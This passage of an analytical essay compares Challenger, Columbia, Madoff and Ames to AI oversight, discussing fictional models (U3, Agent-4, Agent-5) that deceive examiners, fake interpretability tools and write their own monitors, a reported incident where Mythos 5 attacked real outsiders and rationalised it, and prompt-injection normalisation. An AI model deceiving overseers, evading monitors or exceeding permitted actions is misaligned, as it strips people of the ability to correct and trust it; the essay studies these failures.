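| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint flexed | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and accepted it because a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
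| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot got past the main ring in several joints and heat reached a backup ring | Judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup eroded too | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

Managers explained the damage each time, blaming holes in the insulating putty, then an extreme change in Florida's weather, then a leak test run at too low a pressure. Some of these explanations were probably right. But the damage kept exceeding what managers had expected, and, according to the commission, they responded by accepting more of it. The booster project stopped logging erosion as an anomaly once it fell within the range of earlier flights, and by 1985 damage that would have shocked everyone in 1980 seemed normal.

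Warnings also lost detail as they moved up to higher-level reviews. Thiokol's analysis of the cold January flight was 18 pages long at a mid-level review and listed low temperature as a concern. Staff then cut it to a one-page chart for the top-level review that didn't mention temperature.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission and wrote his own appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it, he describes how officials noted that a ring had eroded to only a third of the depth at which it would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman wrote that erosion was "a clue that something was wrong," and compared the rings to a new bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

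The clearest case of taking evidence piece by piece came when managers looked at temperature. They compared only the flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern, since some had launched in warm weather and some in cold. The commission included the flights without damage and found that 3 of the 20 flights launched at 66°F or above had damage, compared with all 4 launched at 63°F or below.

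If temperature made no difference, the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times (35 ÷ 10,626). That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission knew the results when it chose the temperature that divided cold flights from warm ones. A stronger objection is that all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the pressure of its leak test, which could itself blow holes in the putty. But among the 15 flights the commission lists at the higher pressure, the joints between segments were damaged on all four cold flights and only two of the eleven warm ones. Chance alone would put all four cold flights among the six damaged ones about once in 91 times. The higher pressure may have made the damage worse, but it doesn't explain why the cold flights were damaged more often than the warm ones.

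NASA and Thiokol could have seen this without new data. They already had every launch temperature and inspection report, but neither compared the temperatures with the reports.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at the planned launch time of the shuttle Challenger, far colder than at any previous launch. Thiokol's engineers told NASA their worries by telephone that evening. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later told the Rogers Commission that sealing a joint with a cold, hardened ring was like shoving a brick into a crack, while a warm ring was more like a sponge. The company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the rings would be at least 53°F, the lowest ring temperature of any previous launch.

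Someone on the line pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left much more soot and that it was blacker. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't, though he had been trying since October to get better data on how cold rings spring back. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, objected to creating a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

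Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching. Thiokol told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. The next day Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew members.

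Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that its motors were ready. That evening, the company was trying to prove that they weren't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He didn't notice the change until several days later. Because the burden of proof had been reversed, inconclusive data that would normally have stopped the launch allowed it to go ahead.

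While questioning Boisjoly, Feynman pointed out that the boosters had six joints of this kind and that five of them held on the fatal flight. An engineer who had proved that cold would make them all fail would have proved something false. The engineers were right that the launch was too dangerous, but they could never have met the standard of proof they faced. Similarly, OpenBrain's safety team could be right that Agent-4 is scheming and still be unable to show that it will do harm on any particular task.

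The two organisations differ in who heard the argument. Mulloy and his superior at Marshall thought they had resolved the matter at their level, so the officials with final authority over the launch never learned of it, as several later told the commission. The launch director said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. At OpenBrain, the researchers put their case directly to the leadership, and later to government officials.

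### Pictures nobody took

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing about 82 seconds after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) investigated why managers had decided the strike was no threat although their engineers were worried, and why NASA had kept flying for years with a known foam problem.

The shuttle's design rules did not allow foam to come loose, but it had done so on flight after flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers came to treat the damage as something for maintenance crews to repair before the next launch, not as a danger to the shuttle in flight. They kept flying after a significant strike only months before the Columbia accident. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both the Challenger and Columbia inquiries, said she heard "echoes" of Challenger.

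In the Columbia case, unlike the O-ring case, there was a straightforward way to get better evidence. NASA (2013), in a case study of the disaster, describes how Bob Page, who led the group reviewing launch photographs, asked his colleague Wayne Hale about using secret military equipment to photograph the wing in orbit. Hale had the clearance and knew the procedure, and he agreed to pursue it. According to Spaceflight Now, the board counted this as the first of three requests and found at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Managers let none of the requests go through. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

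Refusing a test does more harm than discounting a result. The engineers had to argue that the wing was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it, so managers could keep calling the engineers' case unproven. Spaceflight Now reports that the board still found the information available during the flight adequate to work out what the foam had done. That conclusion is easier to reach in hindsight, but it weakens the defence that managers had too little information.

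OpenBrain's safety team also asks for more tests. If the company's leaders really think the evidence is too thin to act on, they have a strong reason to gather more, especially while Agent-4 keeps working. Calling the evidence inconclusive and then declining to collect more doesn't look like an honest attempt to find out the truth.

### Conformity or a deliberate trade?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan draws on years of work with the Challenger records to argue that managers were following the rules as their group had come to understand them. She rejects the popular story that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Engineers and managers analysed each new kind of damage, judged it acceptable through the official procedures, and used that judgment as the starting point for the next one. Budgets and schedules shaped what everyone regarded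 as reasonable, without anyone having to consciously set safety aside. She thinks that even on the night before the launch, people were conforming to normal practice.

Much of the commission's own evidence fits her account. The commission found that neither Thiokol's managers nor the booster managers at Marshall believed the erosion was critical. The official who signed the 1983 waiver remembered the boosters as one of the least worrying parts of the programme. Boisjoly himself had prepared the engineering case for continuing to fly in normal temperatures. Hardy promised to respect Thiokol's objection, which a man determined to launch at any cost would not have done.

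There is also evidence of a more deliberate trade of safety for other goals. Six months before the Challenger disaster, Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a failed joint could cost lives. Mulloy acknowledged saying, more or less, that a 53°F rule might delay the launch until April. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described "intense schedule pressure" from a deadline for adding a section to the International Space Station.

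NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Rogers Commission's view that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. These charges differ because a manager who should have known may have been careless or deceived himself, but only one who knew could have made a deliberate trade-off.

Feynman's appendix supports something between the two readings. He wrote that officials had "fooled themselves", and he found another example in the shuttle's main engines. At first, NASA would approve a part for a given running time only if two samples had lasted twice as long without failing. Then turbine blades began to crack, in one case by 1,375 seconds. Officials set the limit at 1,375 seconds, without halving it. They later decided that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.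 Each change may have seemed sensible to the people who made it, as Vaughan would expect, but every change in this example also made flights easier to approve. If officials had only been muddled, some of their revisions would probably have made approval harder.

Vaughan's account fits the years of slow drift better than it fits the final evening, when Thiokol's managers dropped a standard of proof they had always followed. Customer pressure explains that reversal more easily than habit does.

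*AI 2027* fits each of the two readings at a different point. Between April and September, OpenBrain patches bad behaviour and moves on, much as NASA did, though OpenBrain has only five months to get used to this and NASA had a little over four years. In the September meetings, the leaders hear the whole case and weigh it against a rival two months behind, which looks more like a deliberate trade. The committee votes to carry on despite the danger, and the leaders are then "all-too-easily convinced" that a few quick fixes have dealt with it.

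### Nothing has gone wrong yet

People who get away with a risk often feel safer afterwards. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in experiments published in *Management Science* in 2008. In one, people judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than like the one who failed. In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on through dangerous weather. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on.

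A safe outcome is often very weak evidence of safety. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. A run of 24 safe flights would happen about 79 percent of the time if the engineers were right, and almost every time if the managers were. The record therefore favours the managers by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, enough to raise someone's confidence in the managers' estimate from 50 to 56 percent. The burned seals on those flights were much stronger evidence, and they supported the engineers' estimate.

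In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the main part of his essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Rehberger's main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system will read. Models can't reliably resist such instructions, yet companies increasingly let them take consequential actions based on text from strangers. Usually nothing bad happens, so companies relax, and some stop having a person check the results. Rehberger argues that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security. Willison had also been wondering whether anyone would care about the problem before it caused serious, well-publicised losses.

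Rehberger's essay is about outside attackers rather than models with plans of their own, and it argues by analogy without measuring how far standards have slipped. His reasoning still applies to OpenBrain. By November 2027, its oversight committee is ready to give Agent-5 more freedom, partly because it decided months ago that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. But Agent-4 has been behaving more cautiously to avoid proving the worriers right.

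## Taking the model's word for it

In the takeover stories, developers who suspect a model of dishonesty ask that same model what it wants. An honest model and a scheming one would both claim to be honest, so the developers are reassured but learn little. Later in the stories, the models also take control of the tests and reports that might have contradicted them.

### Questioning the suspect

In Clymer's story, as Cognitive Revolution presents it, the company's tools pick out only an occasional vague thought from U3's reasoning, such as "grocery store", so anyone who wants to know more has to ask U3. Some of the safety staff worry that if each step of thinking has a small chance of turning good aims into bad ones, and bad aims never turn back, a model that thinks for long enough will probably end up with bad aims. With a chance of one in a million per step, the risk reaches 63 percent after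 a million steps. The staff call this a ratchet, but they have little evidence that it exists.

When engineers question U3, it says it can easily control its thoughts, then gives a heart-warming speech about its love for humanity and apple pie. The lie detectors, which have shown some signs of working, flag nothing. Some people still don't trust U3, but they have no evidence and little time to persuade anybody.

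Agent-3 gives a subtler answer in *AI 2027*. When asked about the AI race, it says there are serious theoretical concerns about whether current methods will work for superintelligence, but that in practice they seem to be working well so far. OpenBrain's staff already believe almost exactly this. On politics, Agent-3 repeats the median view of news outlets and educated elites, unless it knows the user disagrees, in which case it sides with the user. Agent-3 can therefore mislead the staff without plotting anything, because its opinion of OpenBrain's methods is better evidence of what they think than of whether the methods work.

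The American president comes closer to the right question. He is used to people who flatter him and later betray him, and he worries that the AIs could be doing something similar. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient, but its confidence rests partly on the answers its models gave to honesty tests.

### When an answer counts as evidence

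A self-report is evidence of honesty only if a deceptive model would be likely to answer differently. Suppose staff think there is a 10 percent chance that their model is deceiving them, and they ask whether it is loyal. If 99 percent of honest models and 97 percent of deceptive ones would say yes, a yes should lower the staff's estimate only from 10 percent to 9.8 percent.

A no would be much more informative. Deceptive models would give that answer 3 percent of the time, and honest ones only 1 percent of the time, perhaps through confusion or role-play. This likelihood ratio of 3 raises the estimated probability of deception to 25 percent. Asking is worthwhile because it takes little effort and occasionally produces a confession, but a reassuring answer shouldn't reassure anyone very much. People who want good news are tempted to take a speech about loving humanity as a good sign and dismiss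 a confession as a glitch.

The lack of alerts from U3's lie detectors is better evidence of its honesty than what U3 says, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers can check a detector only against statements they already know to be lies, so they can't be sure it also works on a lie that a model has kept up undetected for months.

The detector from the first example goes off for 60 percent of deceptive models and 20 percent of honest ones. If it works on U3 and stays silent, a researcher who thought there was a 10 percent chance that U3 was deceptive should lower that to about 5 percent. But if there is an even chance that the detector can't distinguish U3's lies from the truth, and so stays silent 80 percent of the time whatever U3 is doing, a deceptive U3 would pass 60 percent of the time, the average of 40 and 80. The researcher's estimate should then fall only to about 8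 percent. A researcher who started at 60 percent should still think deception 53 percent likely.

Detectives face the same difficulty. They seldom learn much by asking a suspect whether he did it, so they ask where he was on Tuesday evening. A guilty man may have to invent an answer, which becomes useful if detectives can compare it with evidence he doesn't control, such as the account of someone who may have seen him.

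### Where the true evidence runs out

In Clymer's story, the developers have real results until March 2026, when U3 takes over the company's computers. Those results are weak, and the developers can be blamed for making too much of them. Afterwards, U3 makes promising methods of reading its thoughts look worthless and flawed ones look groundbreaking. The staff eagerly accept this as confirmation of its loyalty, but the same results would fool even a dispassionate scientist.

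In *AI 2027*, the change comes slightly later in the project's decline. After the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, weaker AIs can still follow some of its research and flag some of its lies. When people ask Agent-4 to explain itself, it replies that the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations. Some of the work really is too complicated, so this excuse is hard to dismiss outright. But the alignment team grows more suspicious and writes urgent memos, which OpenBrain ignores along with all the others.

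Its successor, Agent-5, knows very well what would make the committee stop, and makes sure that no such evidence appears. It also supplies convincing evidence of its own trustworthiness, including a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless, so even a careful committee member who asked for a demonstration would have seen it pass. From November 2027, then, the committee can stay confident without explaining evidence away.

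The committee still knows where its evidence comes from. Agent-5 designed much of the system that monitors it, and people can read its code but not understand it. By 2028, sceptics are objecting that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. Their opponents reply that the cases are convincing and nothing bad has happened. The sceptics have the better argument, because if Agent-5 could write a convincing case whether or not it was safe, a convincing case is almost no evidence either way. One of the safety cases, which says Agent-5 would refuse malicious requests, is true, but readers couldn't have known that from how well it was written.

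If the committee had distrusted the source, it would have learned only that it knew nothing about Agent-5's aims. It could have learned more a month or two earlier, when Agent-4 was less capable and people could still investigate it.

### What a real model said and did

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, has since measured how well a real model's answers predict its actions. The work followed an accident in July 2026, when the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access and the model targeted people who had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.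 According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

During the exercise, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were simulated characters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether that was a reasonable mistake. They added up to 16 corrections to the notes the model had carried forward from its earlier work. These corrections stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue its task in a simulation without internet access. In others they stopped and asked it about the maintainer and the rules.

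With about four corrections, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and against the rules. With all 16 corrections, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, although the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, gave the same answer but did not attack. The answers were therefore almost useless for telling which models would attack.

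The size of the gap depended on the wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. Opus 5.5 may also have held back partly because it suspected a test, since it mentioned that possibility in its reasoning more often than earlier models did.

Mythos 5 answered questions about the harm correctly but failed to act on its answers, so it did not have to lie to produce this result. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they didn't have enough information about the training to check. U3's interview would have missed this kind of fault even if U3 had answered every question sincerely.

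Mythos 5 also argued badly for conclusions that let it continue. When the researchers asked models whether the maintainer was real, they identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the replies, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model. Most commonly, models cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, as if this showed the maintainer was an AI. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Another argument was that a fair exercise must have a solution, so its designers must control the target. This assumes the designers wanted the model to attack the target. Mythos 5 sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although Anthropic had released it in June of that year.

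All these invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore describe them as "motivated reasoning", probably directed at finishing the task. The term fits the pattern, but it doesn't settle whether a model wants anything in the way that Kunda's students did. In practice, a developer who questions the model is relying on answers that share the developer's own bias, since the work continues only if both conclude that the model is doing nothing wrong.

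The researchers themselves had to rely heavily on the models' answers and written reasoning, and they say it is unclear how to verify either. But some of what they read was unflattering to the models, which makes it more credible, since a model trying to impress its examiners would be unlikely to write it. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or against the rules.

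### How well models know themselves

A sincere answer can also be wrong because the model doesn't know why it did something. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument that left out the real reason.

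Later that year, Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, tested models' knowledge of their internal states more directly. He artificially activated a model's internal pattern for a concept, then asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, and it almost never reported a planted thought when there was none. In this experiment, a yes was strong evidence of a planted thought, but the model also said no in most of the cases where Lindsey had planted one, so a no was only weak evidence that he hadn't.

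Another of Lindsey's tests raises a bigger problem for asking models about their intentions. He inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident. If he also planted the matching concept in the model's earlier internal activity, they more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. The answers weren't pure invention, since they depended on something inside the model, but an experimenter could change what the model took its intention to be.

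These models are now more than a year old. Newer ones may know themselves better, but that would help only if they also reported what they knew. UK AISI compared what models told users with their private reasoning in cases where a model's earlier work already included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. What Anthropic's Mythos Preview told users didn't match its private reasoning in 65 percent of these cases, against 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute doesn't know why, and the models' awareness of being tested may have affected the results. Because the figures cover only cases of continued sabotage, they don't show how often Mythos Preview misleads users in ordinary work.

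Asking a model a question can also change what it appears to know. In Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. It might have noticed earlier without writing it down, or the question might have given it the idea.

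### Madoff's account number

People have long experience investigating suspects who lie. Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran a Ponzi scheme until he confessed in December 2008. He claimed to earn his clients steady profits by trading shares and options, but he paid their withdrawals with other clients' deposits. His regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had examined or investigated him five times before he confessed.

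The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, published his account of the failure in September 2009. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009), he found that the agency had received "more than ample information" from detailed complaints to justify a thorough investigation. He counted six substantive complaints, the first in 1992. The best known came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who in 2005 listed about 30 warning signs and argued that Madoff was probably running a Ponzi scheme.

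SEC staff questioned Madoff repeatedly and noticed that some of his answers were evasive or contradictory, but accepted his explanations. They never confirmed with an independent party that he was making the trades he described. In 2004, examiners drafted a letter asking another regulator for his trading data but didn't send it because they thought the data would take too long to review.

Investigators could have made an even simpler check in May 2006, when Madoff testified and gave them his account number at the Depository Trust Company, which holds shares on behalf of American brokers. He later told Kotz that he had expected them to call the company and discover the fraud within days. Its records would have shown billions of dollars' worth of shares if he had been trading on the scale he claimed, but not if he was running a Ponzi scheme. The investigators instead spent their time on Madoff's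 own statements, which had a likelihood ratio near 1 because they would have looked much the same in either case, and didn't make the phone call that could have settled the matter.

The SEC's failed examinations also did harm because Madoff cited them to reassure hesitant prospective clients. The clients took them as an independent check, though the examiners had relied largely on what Madoff told them. OpenBrain's president is in a similar position to these clients when the company vouches for its models.

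Explaining away was only part of what went wrong at the SEC. Kotz found no evidence that staff had improper ties to Madoff that affected their work. Many were inexperienced, and several teams concentrated on whether he was trading ahead of his customers' orders, an offence they understood better. That looks more like honest misreading than self-deception. It is harder to excuse the staff for accepting contradictory answers from an eminent financier, because they noticed the contradictions and still didn't check the facts with anyone else.

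### Ames's new Jaguar

The CIA's failure to catch Aldrich Ames is an example with stronger signs of an unwelcome conclusion. The FBI arrested Ames, a CIA employee, in February 1994, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). He had been spying for Moscow for nearly nine years. His victims included numerous CIA and FBI sources, most of whom were executed and some imprisoned, according to ClearanceJobs' *Lessons from Aldrich Ames* (2022).

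The CIA began losing its Soviet agents in 1985, so quickly that its officers knew something was badly wrong. They had an explanation that didn't involve a current colleague. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who defected to the Soviet Union that year, had betrayed some operations. But Howard couldn't have known about several of the lost agents, so someone or something else must have exposed them. Officers also considered whether the Soviets were reading their communications. Each theory was worth checking, but the search moved slowly for years.

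Ames, meanwhile, was spending far more than he earned. Burgess (2021), in *CIA Traitor Aldrich Ames Pleaded Guilty to Espionage for Russia*, mentions a house and a Jaguar that Ames couldn't have afforded on a government salary. He paid $540,000 in cash for the house in 1989, when he earned less than $70,000 a year. A colleague reported her suspicions that November. Ames said the money came from his wife's family in Colombia, and his superiors took years to find out that it didn't.

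Ames also passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. A polygraph records physical signs of stress, such as changes in breathing and sweating, while someone answers questions, so a spy who stays calm may pass. The second pass adds less evidence than the first if the same composure got him through both. Like U3's silent detectors, the tests gave people who already doubted that Ames was the spy a reason to look elsewhere.

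In 1992, the CIA investigator Sandy Grimes found better evidence by comparing Ames's bank deposits with the dates of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat. Large deposits had followed the lunches. Ames had reported the lunches himself, as part of his job, but he didn't control the bank's records.

The Moscow Times' *Ames Case* reports that the Senate committee accused the CIA of "gross negligence" and described a bureaucracy "excessively tolerant of serious personal and professional misconduct". Officials had often mentioned Ames as a suspect, according to Deseret News' *CIA Chief Called Too Lenient in Ames Case* (1994). The Ames case is a better example of explaining away than the SEC case, because CIA officers whose job was to doubt foreigners' claims were less sceptical of a colleague's. Still, slow work and poor cooperation between offices would have caused some of the same delay even if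 nobody had wanted Ames to be innocent.

### What changes when the hazard can lie

Madoff and Ames resemble the AIs in takeover stories more than the shuttle's seals do, because they could respond to an investigation. SEC staff could question Madoff all week and learn mainly what he wanted them to believe. Each inspection he survived also helped him attract money, just as each test Agent-4 passes brings it more responsibility, whereas a seal gained no new powers from a clean inspection. More checks can therefore make people less safe if they all depend on the cooperation of the person or AI being checked.

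The comparison is less fair to investigators than it seems, because both men are famous for having been guilty. Many honest fund managers have good years, and many loyal officials marry into money. The CIA had already made the opposite mistake under James Angleton, its counterintelligence chief until 1974, whose hunt for Soviet moles damaged the careers of loyal officers. The agency's distaste for that episode made it slower to suspect its own people in the 1980s. An AI company would also be wrong to treat every reassuring answer as proof of treachery, because honest models would give those answers too.

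Madoff and Ames also knew the truth about themselves and hid it. But Mythos 5 could answer correctly that an attack would harm someone and then carry it out, and the models in Lindsey's experiment could be wrong about their own intentions. When a model's answer doesn't match its behaviour, investigators have enough reason to distrust the answer and watch what the model does, but they can't assume it has a secret plan.

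The greatest practical difference is who controls the records. Madoff had no control over the Depository Trust Company's records, and Ames had none over his bank's. But OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity and lets Agent-5 design much of the monitoring, so it has fewer and fewer records that the models it suspects haven't touched. A real developer could avoid this by keeping logs on machines that its models can't alter and having people outside the project check them. It would have to do this before the models gain control of the logs, because after that the logs can't be used as an independent check.

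Developers have an advantage over the SEC and the CIA because they can copy and freeze their suspect. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who isolate versions of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and ask each the same questions about its past research. The copies all give the same excuse, that the work is too complicated to explain, but they contradict one another when the researchers press for details. The team also trains a new lie detector on lies it has found in Agent-4's messages, replacing earlier detectors that companies had ignored because they raised so many false alarms. The team uses the contradictions and the new detector to show that Agent-4 has been hiding what it knows, and OpenBrain finally shuts it down.

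The method works because honest copies can agree by remembering what happened, while dishonest ones have to invent the same details. If each invented answer had ten equally likely versions, two copies would match on three unrelated questions only once in 1,000 tries. But copies of one network think alike and might well invent the same thing, as Agent-4's do with their first excuse, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two human witnesses. A contradiction is more informative, provided the researchers can check the disputed detail against a record and rule out an honest copy that doesn't know the answer.

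## Competition, money and the decision to continue

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, which allows outside researchers to question copies of Agent-4. In the race ending, the same committee hears the same evidence and votes 6–4 to carry on. Its members disagree about how dangerous Agent-4 is, and they also have to guess what a rival would do if OpenBrain paused.

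### From the memo to the vote

The public learns about Agent-4 in October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The newspaper also reports that Agent-4 is extraordinarily persuasive and could help someone make biological weapons. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and one in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. The technology industry and the intelligence agencies respond that America is in an arms race it has to win.

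White House officials were already frightened by the speed of AI progress, and they now also worry that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. They consider replacing its chief executive but back off when employees protest. They also expand the government's contract with the company to create the oversight committee, which includes both government employees and OpenBrain's leaders. Some of the people who decide whether to stop using Agent-4 are therefore judging their own company's product.

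The alignment researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4, because they see a serious chance of an AI takeover if the company keeps trusting it. Less worried researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. America would lose its lead in a slowdown unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive, who is only pretending to be neutral, then suggests continuing at almost full speed, with more safety training for Agent-4 and better monitoring. He presents this as a compromise, but it gives the less worried side the decision it wanted.

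After the vote, OpenBrain edits the written principles that Agent-4 is meant to follow and retrains it a little with a new technique. The warning signs go away. About ten alignment researchers keep looking for ways to catch Agent-4, but it is improving much faster than they are, and the company ignores their new memos as it did the earlier ones.

The reply to the researchers combined two arguments. The first was that the evidence was inconclusive, which, if true, means Agent-4 may not be dangerous. The second, about DeepCent, could justify continuing even if everyone agreed that Agent-4 was dangerous. A committee member who voted to continue only because of DeepCent would be knowingly taking a risk.

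### When the gamble is right

An example with invented numbers shows when such a gamble makes sense. Suppose the harm from a catastrophe is 100 and the harm from losing the race is 30. The company's model is misaligned with probability 0.3. The rival is less careful, so its model is misaligned with probability 0.4. The winning model causes a catastrophe if it is misaligned.

If the company continues, it wins, and its expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30. If it pauses, it repairs its model, but the rival may win in the meantime. If the rival wins, the expected loss is 30 for losing the race plus 0.4 × 100 = 40 for the risk of catastrophe, or 70 in all.

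| Chance that the rival wins if the company pauses | Cost of pausing | Cost of continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 70 = 56 | 30 | Continue |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 70 = 14 | 30 | Pause |

When the rival is likely to win, a committee can accept a 30 percent chance of catastrophe without deceiving itself or being motivated by national pride or profit. Pausing loses 56 points, and the danger of the rival's model accounts for 32 of them, which is already more than the loss from continuing.

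When the rival probably won't win, the company should pause. But suppose the committee talks itself into lowering its estimated probability of misalignment from 0.3 to 0.05. It then calculates an expected loss of 5 from continuing, compared with 14 from pausing, so it continues. The real expected loss from continuing is still 30, so the committee's false belief has increased the expected loss by 16 points.

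Continuing looks better as soon as the committee's estimate drops below 0.14, well before it reaches 0.05. Explaining away a single warning sign could lower the estimate that far. A probability of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7. If the committee decides that a sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 was noise, the odds fall to 1 to 7, or a probability of about 0.13.

The committee could also deceive itself about the rival. If it leaves its estimate for its own model at 0.3 but talks itself into raising the rival's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.5, pausing seems to cost 35 and the committee continues. An outsider who checked only how it had handled the evidence about its own model would find nothing wrong. This wishful thinking takes the form of pessimism about somebody else, and it is hard to correct because rivals keep their progress secret.

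The example leaves out a great deal, including that a company that continues may lose anyway and that a pause may not fix anything. The company's choices stay the same even if the harm from a catastrophe is set at 1,000 instead of 100, to meet the objection that human extinction is far more than three times as bad as losing a race. The company should still continue when the rival has an 80 percent chance of winning and pause when it has a 20 percent chance. The higher figure only raises the break-even point from a 43 percent chance that the rival wins to 70 percent, because a worse catastrophe makes the rival's model more frightening as well as the company's own.

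### If the rival were the real reason

A committee that continues because of a rival should reconsider if the rival becomes less of a threat. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has fallen from two months behind to three by November. China's leader, scared by his own safety researchers' case that the AIs are misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and most Americans favour negotiating. But when OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", he nods and the race continues.

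In October, a narrow lead was a reason not to stop, and a treaty seemed too unlikely to plan for. A month later, the lead is wider and China is asking for a treaty. Both changes should weaken the case against a pause, but the leaders treat their improved position as another reason to continue. This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than the October vote, because their conclusion stayed the same after one of the main reasons for it had weakened.

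The leaders have a partial defence, because by then Agent-5 is giving them fabricated evidence that it can be trusted, and some of their confidence comes from that evidence. They might also doubt that China would honour a treaty. But they could have tested that doubt by negotiating while the work continued, and they would have lost very little by doing so.

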